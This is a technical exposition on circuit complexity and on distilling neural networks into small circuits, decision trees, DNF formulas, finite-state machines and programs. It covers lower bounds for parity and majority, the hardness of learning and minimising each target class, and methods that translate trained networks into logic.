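Adding a third layer of gates to the two in a DNF formula can greatly reduce the number of gates needed. For the parity of 100 bits, a DNF formula needs $2^{99}$ terms. A depth-3 circuit can instead split the bits into ten groups of ten. Each group's parity, and the negation of that parity, can be written as an AND of 512 ORs. A DNF formula of 512 terms then combines the ten results, and its AND gates can absorb the ANDs below them. The circuit has 10,753 gates in total, far fewer than the DNF formula but many more than the 99 needed with XOR gates.

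More layers bring the size down further, but no fixed number of layers is enough as $n$ grows. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, proved that AND/OR circuits of constant depth need more than polynomially many gates for parity, even with unlimited fan-in. Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, sharpened this to an exponential bound. For large enough $n$, no circuit of depth $k$ and size

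$$2^{(1/10)^{k/(k-1)}\, n^{1/(k-1)}}$$

computes parity, while circuits of size $n\,2^{n^{1/(k-1)}}$ do exist. With polynomially many gates, the depth has to grow roughly like $\log n / \log\log n$.

The proof removes one layer of the circuit at a time. Each step fixes most of the inputs to random values. The function of the remaining inputs is still parity or its negation, but an AND of ORs at the bottom of the circuit usually becomes simple enough to rewrite as an OR of small ANDs. This puts two layers of OR gates next to each other, and they merge into one. Repeating the step eventually produces a depth-2 circuit that is too small to compute parity. Håstad's main lemma bounds the probability that this rewriting fails. If every OR has at most $t$ inputs and each variable stays free with a small probability $p$, the probability that the AND of ORs cannot be written as an OR of ANDs of fewer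 than $s$ literals is less than $(5pt)^s$.

These bounds describe how the required size grows with $n$, and they rule out very little at sizes a person might read. For 100 bits and depth 3, Håstad's formula gives a lower bound of less than two gates, and the theorem applies only to larger $n$.

Accepting lower fidelity does not help shallow AND/OR circuits approximate parity. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, proved that a circuit of depth $d$ and size $S$ agrees with parity on at most a fraction $1/2 + 2^{-\Omega(n/(\log S)^{d-1})}$ of uniform inputs. Lower fidelity may help with other functions. For each $k$, Håstad's earlier paper constructs functions that have linear-size circuits of depth $k$ but need exponential size at depth $k-1$. But as Håstad points out, a constant answer agrees with these functions on most inputs, just as a one-leaf tree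 nearly matches the OR of ten ANDs.

Changing the gates can matter more than adding layers. The majority function is a single threshold gate. For 21 inputs, an exact DNF formula needs one term for every set of 11 inputs, or 352,716 terms, and an exact tree needs 705,432 leaves. Adding more AND/OR layers does not solve this size problem in general, because majority is at least as hard as parity. Furst and colleagues show this by building parity out of majority gates. A majority gate with some constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ variables equal 1, and parity is a simple combination of such tests. For 20 bits, a depth-2 circuit of 21 threshold gates computes parity. The first 20 gates test whether at least 1, 2, and so on up to 20 inputs equal 1, and the last gate gives their results alternating weights of +1 and −1 and outputs 1 when the sum reaches 1.

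Majority is easier than parity to approximate. In *Approximation by DNF*, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that for any constant error rate between 0 and 1/2, a DNF formula with $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ terms can approximate majority on uniform inputs, and that this size is optimal up to the constant in the exponent. For 10,000 inputs, the exponent drops from about 9,993 to the order of 100. The rule "at least 5,001 of these inputs are true" fits on one line, but a DNF formula that approximates it is still far too long to be practical.

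### A network is already close to a threshold circuit

A neuron that switches from 0 to 1 at a cutoff is a threshold gate, so a network of such neurons is already a threshold circuit. Most trained networks pass graded values between layers, but computers store each value in a limited number of bits, so a circuit can carry it on a set of Boolean wires.

The remaining step is to replace the network's operations with gates. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) uses a lemma that any function from $c$ bits to $d$ bits has a circuit of depth 3 with at most $(2^c + c + 1)d$ gates. The circuit essentially lists all $2^c$ cases. For an activation function that turns one 8-bit number into another, the bound is 2,120 gates. Threshold gates can also add many such numbers in constant depth, so the depth of the whole circuit is proportional to the number of layers in the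 network.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) carries this out for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It assumes a precision of $c \log n$ bits for inputs of length $n$, so a table of all cases has only $n^c$ entries. A transformer with $d$ layers then has a threshold circuit of polynomial size and depth $3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)d$, where $d_\oplus$ is the depth needed to add $n$ numbers. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that such a transformer therefore cannot compute any function outside the corresponding circuit class. Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers of this precision can simulate every circuit family in the class when the input includes enough extra "pause" positions.

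Some binarised neural networks have no equivalent DNF formula of polynomial size. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) gives a polynomial-time translation of any CNF formula into such a network, with inputs coded as ±1, and some CNF formulas have no equivalent DNF formula of polynomial size. In *On Translations Between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, De Colnet and Marquis completed a map of such relations among decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, two kinds of Boolean network and several logical forms. For every pair of classes, the map shows whether a translation of polynomial size or polynomial running time exists. Boix-Adserà proposes extending a similar map for distillation to circuits of various sizes, depths and gate types.

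It is therefore easy to convert a network of limited precision into a shallow threshold circuit with perfect fidelity, but the circuit is no more readable than the weights. For a network with 20 inputs and 100 hidden neurons that store 8-bit values, the tables for the activation functions take about 212,000 gates, and the sums take more. If the network computes parity, 21 threshold gates could replace all of it.

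The two circuits also differ in what their gates mean. Every gate in the small circuit except the last tests whether at least $k$ inputs equal 1, while a typical gate in the large circuit might compute the fifth bit of a partial sum. A useful student needs few gates, each with a meaning that a person can state. Finding such a circuit is computationally hard even when one exists.

### What programs add

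Parity needs a new circuit for every input length, but one program covers all of them:

```python
p = 0
for bit in x: p = p ^ bit
return p
```

The symbol `^` stands for XOR. The loop runs once per bit, and the variable `p` records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Unrolling the loop for 20 bits gives a chain of 19 XOR gates, because the first pass only copies the first bit. For a million bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates, while the program still has three lines.

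Programs can also reuse an operation on different inputs. A program that compares ten pairs of numbers can define the comparison once and call it ten times, so a reader has to understand and check only one definition. A circuit can reuse a gate's output, but it needs ten copies of the comparison circuit to compare the ten pairs.

Loops also help when the number of steps depends on the input. Le and Weber's graph task allowed a path of at most two edges, which a short DNF formula can express. If the path may have any length, AND/OR circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot decide whether one exists. Furst and colleagues proved this for the table of which vertices can reach which. A program can start from one vertex and keep adding the neighbours of those it has reached until nothing changes. The program is a few lines long for a graph of any size, though the number of passes grows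 with the longest route it has to follow.

Some circuit families fall between separate circuits and full programs because their circuits follow a common pattern. Complexity theorists call a family uniform if one program, with tight limits on its memory or running time, can write out the circuit for every input length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves that the circuits for log-precision transformers are uniform in a strict sense, so a single sentence of first-order logic, extended with a quantifier for "most positions", can describe such a transformer on inputs of every length. But the construction has to account for all the trained weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the sentence is short.

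No target class can represent every function compactly. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ Boolean functions of 20 inputs but fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so most of these functions need a program of about 131 kilobytes, as long as a full table of their answers. Allowing errors shrinks DNF formulas only slightly. Blais and Tan proved that, for almost every function of $n$ bits, a DNF formula with a constant error rate needs at least on the order of $2^n/n$ terms. A short student can exist only if the teacher's function has some regularity that the target class can express briefly.

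| Target class | Compact | Blows up |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Functions that a few tests settle on every branch | OR of ten ANDs (1,024 leaves that answer 0); majority of 21 bits (705,432 leaves); parity of 20 bits (1,048,576 leaves) |
| DNF formula | OR of ten ANDs (10 terms) | Its negation (1,024 terms); majority of 21 bits (352,716 terms); parity of 20 bits (524,288 terms) |
| AND/OR circuit of constant depth | OR of ten ANDs and its negation; addition of two binary numbers | Parity, majority, multiplication and graph reachability as $n$ grows |
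| Threshold circuit of constant depth | Majority (1 gate); parity of 20 bits (21 gates) | Almost all functions; probably graph reachability, though nobody has proved it |
| Circuit of any depth, fan-in two | Parity of 20 bits (19 XOR gates); majority (about five gates per input) | Almost all functions; any task with inputs of unlimited length, which needs a circuit for each length |
| Program | Parity, majority and graph reachability for every $n$, in a few lines each | Functions without regularity (about 131 kilobytes for most functions of 20 bits) |

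## Why the smallest circuit or program is hard to find

A short circuit or program for a teacher can exist even when there is no known practical way to find it. The difficulty depends on whether the search algorithm learns from random samples, learns from queries, or shrinks an existing model. Shrinking starts from a complete description, such as a circuit of 10,000 gates, and looks for the smallest equivalent. Distillation with weight access is closest to shrinking, because the network is itself a large circuit.

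The difficulty also depends on the form the answer must take. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, calls a learner proper if its output always belongs to the class it is learning. An improper learner may return any predictor that runs fast. For example, suppose a teacher with 100 inputs computes a DNF formula with three terms. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that finding such a formula from samples is NP-hard. But every three-term formula is equivalent to an AND of ORs of at most three literals, and that form is easy to learn. The learner starts with all 1.3 million such ORs and deletes each one that equals 0 on a sample where the teacher outputs 1. The AND of the remaining ORs predicts well but may contain thousands of them. In distillation, the teacher is already a good predictor that nobody can read, so the learner needs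 to be proper, or at least produce a short output.

### Data is rarely the obstacle

Boix-Adserà proves that $\lceil \log(1/\delta)/\epsilon \rceil$ samples are enough for distillation when students of arbitrarily high fidelity are attainable. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, that is 300 samples. For example, suppose the inputs are bit strings of any length and the longest of the 300 samples has 37 bits. The method in the proof returns a student that matches the teacher on every string of up to 37 bits. With at least 95% probability, no more than 1% of inputs are longer than the longest sample, so the student has at least 99% fidelity. But finding that student is slow, because checking one candidate on all those strings takes about 275 billion comparisons.

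With finitely many inputs, this kind of distillation needs no samples. The student must succeed under every distribution, including the uniform one, where a small enough error rate means no errors. So for every teacher, the target class must contain a member that agrees with it on every input, and a search given enough time can find that member from the teacher's description alone.

The agnostic version, which requires only a student close to the best available, can need far more data. Boix-Adserà constructs a case with $2m$ possible inputs in which every algorithm needs at least $m/(20000\,\epsilon^2)$ samples. For 20 Boolean inputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 262,144 samples. The teacher in this case always outputs 0. The inputs come in pairs, and every student is wrong on exactly one input of each pair, so the best student errs on the rarer input of each pair. The algorithm is given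 the full teacher and needs the data only to find out which inputs are more common.

Classes of circuits or programs that people can read are small enough to avoid the worst of this. There are fewer than $2^{813}$ circuits with 20 inputs and 50 gates of fan-in two, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives a bound of about 450,000 samples for $\epsilon = 0.05$. Boix-Adserà notes that the 300-sample result assumes a fixed target class, so it doesn't cover a user who permits larger circuits to reach higher fidelity.

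### Small trees

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that the smallest decision tree is hard to find even with queries. Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. It turns the graph into a function that has one input per vertex and equals 1 only when the inputs set to 1 are exactly the two ends of an edge.

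When all inputs are 0, a correct tree must follow a path that tests at least one end of every edge. Otherwise, setting both ends of an untested edge to 1 would lead to the same leaf, and the tree would wrongly answer 0. The variables on this path therefore form a vertex cover, so a graph that needs a large cover also needs a large tree.

In this simple form, the difference in cover size is small compared with the rest of the tree. For a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges, the proof guarantees a tree of size at most 15,210 if the graph has a cover of 60 vertices. If every cover needs at least 66 vertices, it guarantees only that the tree has size at least 216. Koch and colleagues therefore add blocks of extra inputs, which multiply the part of the size that depends on the cover. With 9,999 extra blocks, the upper bound in the first case becomes 2,115,000 and the lower bound in the second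 becomes 2,160,000, so the size of the smallest tree distinguishes the two cases.

The result holds even if the tree is allowed to be wrong on some constant fraction of inputs. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extended it to trees that are larger than necessary by any constant factor. The proof combines independent copies of the function with XOR, which raises the size ratio to the power of the number of copies. A gap of 1% becomes a factor of two after 70 copies, but the proof only works for smaller error rates as the factor grows.

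NP-hardness describes how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so small cases can still be feasible. The exact method considers every way of fixing some of the inputs to 0 or 1. A computer can handle the $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possibilities for 20 inputs, but not the roughly $5 \times 10^{47}$ for 100 inputs.

Allowing a more expressive kind of output can also make the search easier. Koch and colleagues cite an algorithm by Bshouty (1993) that uses queries to learn any small decision tree in polynomial time, but it returns a depth-3 formula instead of a tree, and the formula may be too long to read.

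### DNF formulas and constant-depth circuits

In 1997, Jackson found a polynomial-time algorithm that uses queries to learn DNF formulas on uniformly random inputs. It relies on the fact, restated in *Learning DNFs under product distributions via μ-biased quantum Fourier sampling* (2018), that under any distribution some parity has a correlation of at least $1/(2s+1)$ with a formula of $s$ terms. For ten terms, that parity (or its negation) agrees with the formula on at least 52.4% of inputs. The algorithm uses queries to find the parity, gives more weight to the inputs the parity gets wrong, and repeats. After enough rounds, a vote among the parities is right on nearly all inputs.

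The output is a threshold of parities, which is a vote among parity functions. A standard bound on such votes allows about 4,000 parities for a ten-term formula at 99% fidelity, so the student could be much harder to read than the original formula. Feldman proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard, even with queries, if the output must be a DNF formula.

Jackson's method also depends on the input distribution. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) points out that the method's search for parities relies on the inputs being independent of one another. Angluin and Kharitonov (1995) gave a reason to expect that no such algorithm exists for arbitrary distributions. As *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) explains, if a suitable one-way function exists (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert), then either random samples alone are enough to learn DNF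 formulas efficiently or queries do not help.

*Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability* (Linial, Mansour and Nisan, 1993) showed how to learn deeper AND/OR circuits from uniformly random samples alone. If 0 and 1 are coded as −1 and +1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and each product is a parity up to sign. The majority of three inputs, for example, is $(a+b+c-abc)/2$. Shallow circuits barely correlate with large parities, so for a circuit of size $S$ and depth $d$ and a target error $\epsilon$, products of more than about $(\log(S/\epsilon))^d$ inputs contribute almost nothing. The algorithm estimates the weights of the smaller products and predicts the sign of their weighted sum. For majority, keeping only the single-input terms gives $(a+b+c)/2$, which has the correct sign on all eight inputs.

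For a fixed depth and polynomial size, the running time is quasi-polynomial ($n$ raised to a power of $\log n$). Kharitonov showed in 1993 that algorithms with queries cannot be much faster, assuming that factoring large integers is hard enough. The output is again hard to read, because with 100 inputs and products of up to five of them, it has about 79 million weights.

### Threshold circuits can hide a key

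Even predicting a circuit's outputs is intractable when the circuit can use threshold gates, assuming that certain problems in number theory are hard. In *Number-theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-random Functions*, Naor and Reingold (1997) built a pseudorandom function that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute. A secret key selects the function, and under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm that queries it can distinguish it from a random function.

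The key is a list of secret numbers $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$. On input $x$, the function multiplies $a_0$ by every $a_i$ for which $x_i = 1$, raises a public number $g$ to that product modulo a prime, and reduces the result to a single bit. Suppose an efficient learner could query this function and then predict its value on new inputs with 60% accuracy. The same learner would be right only half the time on a table of coin flips, so its accuracy could be used to distinguish the function from the table. If the function is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm can do this, so no such learner exists, whatever form its answer takes.

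### Finite-state machines are an exception

A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of states according to a table, and gives an answer that depends on the state where it stops. Learning such a machine from samples is hard. Kearns and Valiant proved that even predicting its answers is intractable under cryptographic assumptions.

The smallest machine becomes easy to find when the learner can query a teacher. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced an algorithm for this called L\*. It keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings, and each cell holds the teacher's answer for the string formed by joining the two. L\* treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state. It adds a state whenever adding a symbol to a beginning produces a row that differs from all the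 existing ones.

Suppose the teacher answers 1 when the number of 1s in the string is a multiple of three. With only the empty ending, L\* sees two kinds of row and builds a machine with two states. That machine answers 0 on 111, where the teacher answers 1. The mistake shows that 1 and 11 are different states, since a further 1 leads to the answer 0 after the first and 1 after the second. L\* adds the ending 1 as a column:

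| Beginning | With nothing added | With 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a 0 to any of these beginnings leaves its row unchanged, and 111 has the same row as the empty string. The three-state machine is now complete and correct. In general, learning a machine with $s$ states takes at most $s-1$ counterexamples and a polynomial number of queries.

A network can't supply the counterexamples itself, so Angluin proposed comparing the machine with the network on random strings instead. This gives a PAC guarantee, but it can miss rare behaviour. For example, a machine that accepts a single 20-bit password has only 22 states, but finding the password may take a million queries.

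Shrinking a finite-state machine is also fast. Two states are equivalent if every continuation of the input leads to the same answer from both, and merging all equivalent states produces the unique smallest machine. Circuits have no comparable rule, because one function can have several smallest circuits with unrelated gates.

### Shrinking circuits and programs

To shrink a formula, an algorithm has to find a smaller formula that gives the same output on every input. Even checking a candidate is hard, because the two formulas may differ on only one of the $2^n$ possible inputs to $n$ variables. This problem belongs to a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, whose hardest problems are believed to be harder than any in NP. Umans proved in 1998 that shrinking DNF formulas is among the hardest problems in the class. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2008) proved the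 same for formulas of any fixed depth of at least three and for formulas of unlimited depth. Someone who accepts 99% fidelity can check a candidate by sampling inputs, but still has to find a small formula that meets that standard.

Another approach starts from the full table of answers, which for 20 inputs has about a million entries. *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020) reports that finding the smallest DNF formula from the table is NP-hard, and so is finding one within a factor of $(\log N)^\delta$ of the smallest size, for some $\delta > 0$. For general circuits, this task is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes it as one of the few natural problems in NP that nobody has shown to be either easy or NP-complete.

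If the student has to match the teacher only on sampled inputs, the teacher's truth table has blank entries. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that finding the smallest circuit for such a partial table is NP-hard. It also proves that learning short, fast programs from samples is NP-hard, even if the learner may return a somewhat longer program than necessary. Both proofs use randomised reductions, so a fast algorithm for either task would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

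Without a limit on running time, no algorithm can find the smallest equivalent of every program. Given any program $A$, we can write a program $B$ that, on input $n$, runs $A$ for $n$ steps and returns 1 if $A$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. $B$ is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when $A$ never stops, and no algorithm can decide whether every given $A$ stops.

The length of the shortest program that prints a given string is also uncomputable. If an algorithm could compute it, a short program could use that algorithm to go through all strings, find the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits, and print it. But that program would itself be shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

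When inputs have a fixed length, a limit of $t$ steps makes both problems computable, because an algorithm can run every candidate for $t$ steps and discard those that have not finished. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) describe studying such time-limited problems as a way to ask whether anyone can find short descriptions efficiently. Trying every candidate is impractical, since there are $2^{1200}$ texts of 200 characters at six bits per character.

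| Target class | From samples | With queries | Shrinking a given model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Smallest tree NP-hard; a much larger one takes $n^{O(\log s)}$ time | NP-hard within any constant factor; almost polynomial on uniform inputs | NP-hard within any constant factor |
| DNF formula | Quasi-polynomial on uniform inputs | Polynomial on uniform inputs, but the output is a vote of parities | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
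| AND/OR circuit of constant depth | Quasi-polynomial on uniform inputs; the output is a sum of parities | Probably not much faster | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for formulas |
| Threshold circuit of constant depth | Prediction intractable, under cryptographic assumptions | Same | At least as hard as proving that a formula is never true |
| Finite-state machine | Prediction intractable, under cryptographic assumptions | Polynomial, with counterexamples | Fast |
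| Program | Prediction intractable, under cryptographic assumptions | Same | Uncomputable; exhaustive search with a time limit |

### What the weights change

Access to the weights removes some of these obstacles. If an engineer builds a network that computes the Naor–Reingold function and stores its secret key as weights, reading the weights reveals the key. Results about the difficulty of predicting the network's answers also no longer matter, because running the network produces them.

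The smallest student can be hard to find even with a full description of the teacher. The 2023 proof by Koch and colleagues applies even to algorithms given the input distribution and the whole function, written as a decision tree. Such a tree converts directly into a network with one neuron per leaf, so the proof also applies when the teacher is a network. Boix-Adserà's polynomial-time tree algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it also assumes that the network linearly represents the steps of the small tree, and a network built from a large tree may represent only the large tree's steps. For arbitrary distributions, the algorithm also takes time exponential in the small tree's depth, and the small trees in the proof are deep because one path contains a whole vertex cover.

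For circuits and programs, the simplest example is a teacher network that has memorised its answers. Suppose it stores a table of all 1,048,576 outputs of the Naor–Reingold pseudorandom function on 20 inputs. The function and its key fit in a program of roughly two kilobytes, but a table of coin flips almost never has a student with 99% fidelity that is smaller than about 120 kilobytes. If an efficient algorithm could find the two-kilobyte program, or any other such student well below 120 kilobytes, it would distinguish the pseudorandom table from coin flips. *Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) describes several results that use tests for small circuits to break pseudorandom objects in this way.

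Program obfuscation hides a short program even when the network was built from it. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its answers stay the same but its text reveals as little as possible. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak and colleagues (2001) proved that some programs, however they are rewritten, reveal more than anyone could learn by running them on chosen inputs. They proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to achieve this standard under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

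Suppose an engineer pads a 50-gate circuit to 10,000 gates, obfuscates it and turns every gate of the result into a neuron. If a distillation algorithm could recover a small circuit from those weights, it would also have to succeed on the obfuscated version of any other 10,000-gate circuit for the same function. Otherwise, someone could use its success or failure to tell the two obfuscated circuits apart, which the obfuscation is meant to prevent. Obfuscating a circuit and then running the algorithm would therefore be a general method for shrinking circuits. So in the worst case, recovering a small circuit from the weights is at least as hard as shrinking circuits in general.

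### Trained networks are not worst cases

Someone who knew the secret had to design each cryptographic example, whereas ordinary networks come from training. Training is an efficient algorithm that learns from samples, so the hardness results also limit what the teacher network can learn. If training produced a network that could predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs, it would have broken the function. A network can still memorise pseudorandom answers, but one that generalises well must compute something an efficient algorithm can learn.

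The NP-hardness results still apply, because a function can be easy to predict even when its smallest tree or formula is hard to find. To make the search efficient, trained networks would need further structure in their weights to guide it, as the linear representation property does for trees. Boix-Adserà suggests other candidates, including low-rank weight matrices, rarely active neurons, and the attention patterns of transformers.

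*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much intermediate steps can help learning. A single threshold gate reads the most recent bits of a string and appends one new bit, and this is repeated many times to produce a final answer. Learning to predict the final answer from input–answer pairs is intractable under cryptographic assumptions. If the learner also sees the appended bits, each step is a separate example of the gate's behavior, and learning takes polynomial time.

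The advantage can disappear if the steps come from two rules that always reach the same answer in different ways. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can then be intractable again, even when every training example is labeled with the rule that produced it, because the learner may be unable to tell which rule applies to a new input. They study the written reasoning used to train language models, so their result extends to a network's activations only by analogy. Distillation may face a similar difficulty, because a network might also compute the same kind of answer in different ways on different inputs.

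## Translating a trained network into logic

Finding the smallest circuit for a whole network is intractable in the worst case. A single unit is a much smaller problem because its behaviour often fits in a table, so several methods convert a trained network one unit at a time. They restrict each unit to 0/1 inputs and a 0/1 output, record its outputs in a table, simplify the table into a formula, and connect the formulas as the units were connected. Much of this work comes from engineers who want to run networks efficiently on FPGAs, which are chips built from small rewritable lookup tables. They usually aim to use fewer gates, whether or not a person can read the resulting circuit.

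### One unit as a truth table

If a unit's inputs and output take a limited number of values, a truth table can describe it completely, however complicated its internal arithmetic, as *LogicNets* (2020) points out. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three 0/1 inputs that outputs 1 when

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \geq 0.52.$$

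| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

To shorten the table, write each row with output 1 as an AND of three literals. Two ANDs that differ only in whether one variable is negated can merge, and that variable drops out. For example, the rows 100 and 110 merge into $A$ AND NOT $C$. Merging every possible pair leaves three ANDs, and each covers a row that the others miss:

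($A$ AND $B$) OR ($A$ AND NOT $C$) OR ($B$ AND NOT $C$).

This is the majority of $A$, $B$ and NOT $C$. Any other weights that give the same eight outputs lead to the same formula. Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed this method in the 1950s. It is exact but takes too long on tables with many inputs, so engineers use heuristics there, which find short formulas without proving they are the shortest.

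The formula can shrink further if some input patterns never occur. Suppose the rows 010 and 101 never occur when the network processes its training data. The method can then assign those two rows whichever outputs make the formula simpler. On the other six rows the output always equals $A$, so the formula reduces to the single literal $A$.

Engineers call such free patterns "don't-cares". *NullaNet* (2018) records only the patterns that each neuron receives on the training data and leaves the others free. It also trains the network with 0/1 activations from the start, so that the tables can match the neurons exactly. If a network is trained with continuous activations, rounding them to 0 or 1 changes what it computes, even before anyone builds a table.

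The formula $A$ gives the wrong answer on both free rows. Its fidelity to the neuron is 100% on the training data but only 75% on uniformly random inputs. Anyone with the weights can compute the neuron's answer for any row, so leaving rows free ignores available information to get a shorter formula. This does no harm if the rows never occur in use, but their absence from a finite training set doesn't prove that they never will.

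Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020), in *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, argue that free rows can help a circuit generalise. Dropping a variable from an AND doubles the number of patterns it covers, and each added pattern differs from an old one in a single bit, so the circuit gives similar inputs the same answer. This may well improve accuracy, but it doesn't make the circuit more faithful to the teacher, because the circuit's answers on the added patterns are chosen without using the teacher's.

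### How tables grow and errors spread

Each extra binary input doubles the size of a complete table, so a neuron with 100 inputs needs about $10^{30}$ rows. Inputs with more than two values make the table grow even faster. A neuron that reads ten 4-bit numbers has 40 input bits, so its table has about a trillion rows. *Efficient Compilation and Mapping of Fixed Function Combinational Logic* (2022) therefore recommends full tables only for neurons with few inputs.

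NullaNet fixes at most one row of a neuron's table per training example. So if a neuron has 100 inputs and the training set has 60,000 examples, almost the entire table is free, and very different formulas can fit the fixed rows equally well. NullaNet also saves gates by minimising the neurons of a layer together, so they can share intermediate results. In one small example, this reduces the number of gates from 13 to seven.

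Even if every formula matches its neuron well, the circuit can fail. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each formula is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole layer is right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Many of these errors would be harmless in the original network, because the next neuron would often give the same output. Free rows make the errors more likely to spread. In the example above, suppose the correct pattern is 001, but an error in $A$ changes it to 101. The original neuron outputs 0 for both patterns, but the shortened formula outputs 1 for 101, which passes the error to the next layer.

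Brudermueller and colleagues' experiments show that conversion can fail badly. For each neuron, they trained a random forest (a few decision trees combined by voting) to predict the neuron's rounded output from the rounded outputs of the previous layer. They then turned the trees into AND gates and inverters. One task was to decide which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding needed hospital treatment. A network with 12 hidden neurons was right in 83.28% of cases, and a circuit of 50,684 gates had the same accuracy. A network with 22 hidden neurons reached 85.93%, but neither of its circuits exceeded 60% (guessing would give 50%).

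The largest network had 60 hidden neurons and predicted how many years patients with HIV would survive. It was right in 75.58% of cases. The better of its two circuits had about 2.1 million gates and was right in 39.39% of cases, compared with 33.33% for guessing. The forests were still more accurate than a direct translation of the network's arithmetic in six of eight comparisons, but that baseline was very weak. The comparisons measure only accuracy, so even the successful circuit may give different answers from its network for many patients.

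### Exact conversions

Shi and colleagues avoid these errors by making every step exact. Their method applies to networks with 0/1 inputs and neurons that switch between 0 and 1 at a threshold. It represents each neuron as an ordered binary decision diagram, a decision tree whose branches may merge and whose tests come in the same order on every path. For the three-input neuron, a tree needs five tests but the diagram needs only four, because the two paths that test $C$ share one node.

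Merging can save far more than this. The bank's rule about ten pairs of warning signs needs 2,047 leaves as a tree but only 20 tests as a diagram. In the diagram, whichever way a pair fails, the path continues to the same test for the next pair.

To build a neuron's diagram, the method processes the inputs in order and tracks the weighted sum so far. Two paths that reach the same point with the same sum can merge. Arbitrary weights may produce a great many different sums, so the general limit on the diagram's size is on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the limit is on the order of $nW$, where $W$ is the sum of their absolute values. For 200 inputs, weights between −10 and 10, and a threshold of zero, the limit is about 400,000 nodes instead of $2^{100}$. Rounding the weights to a fixed number of decimal places allows this faster method to be used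 for most neurons. Shi and colleagues report that it handles hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens in earlier work.

Shi and colleagues then combine the neurons' diagrams gate by gate into one diagram for the whole network, using a more compact relative of these diagrams. Each combination takes time proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, so the total can grow very large, although it stayed manageable for their networks trained on handwritten digits. The final diagram agrees with the network on every input and makes it easy to answer some questions that are hard to answer from a network or an ordinary circuit. *BDD4BNN* (2021) and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) developed the approach further for analysing and verifying binary networks.

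Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, found an exact conversion that needs no 0/1 inputs. It works for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two such neurons that computes $\max(0,u) - \max(0,v) + b$, where $u$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the inputs, and answers "yes" when the result is at least 0. It answers "yes" exactly when

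($b \geq 0$ AND $b - v \geq 0$) OR ($b + u \geq 0$ AND $b + u - v \geq 0$).

The OR comes from the maximum that the network adds, since only one of its two options has to make the result 0 or above. The AND comes from the maximum that it subtracts, since the result must be 0 or above for both options. Each condition in the formula is a linear test of the original inputs. A single layer of $n$ neurons produces up to $2^n$ of these tests, but many may be redundant. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, Snyder and Vishwanath reduced a network with about 700,000 parameters to an OR of six linear tests.

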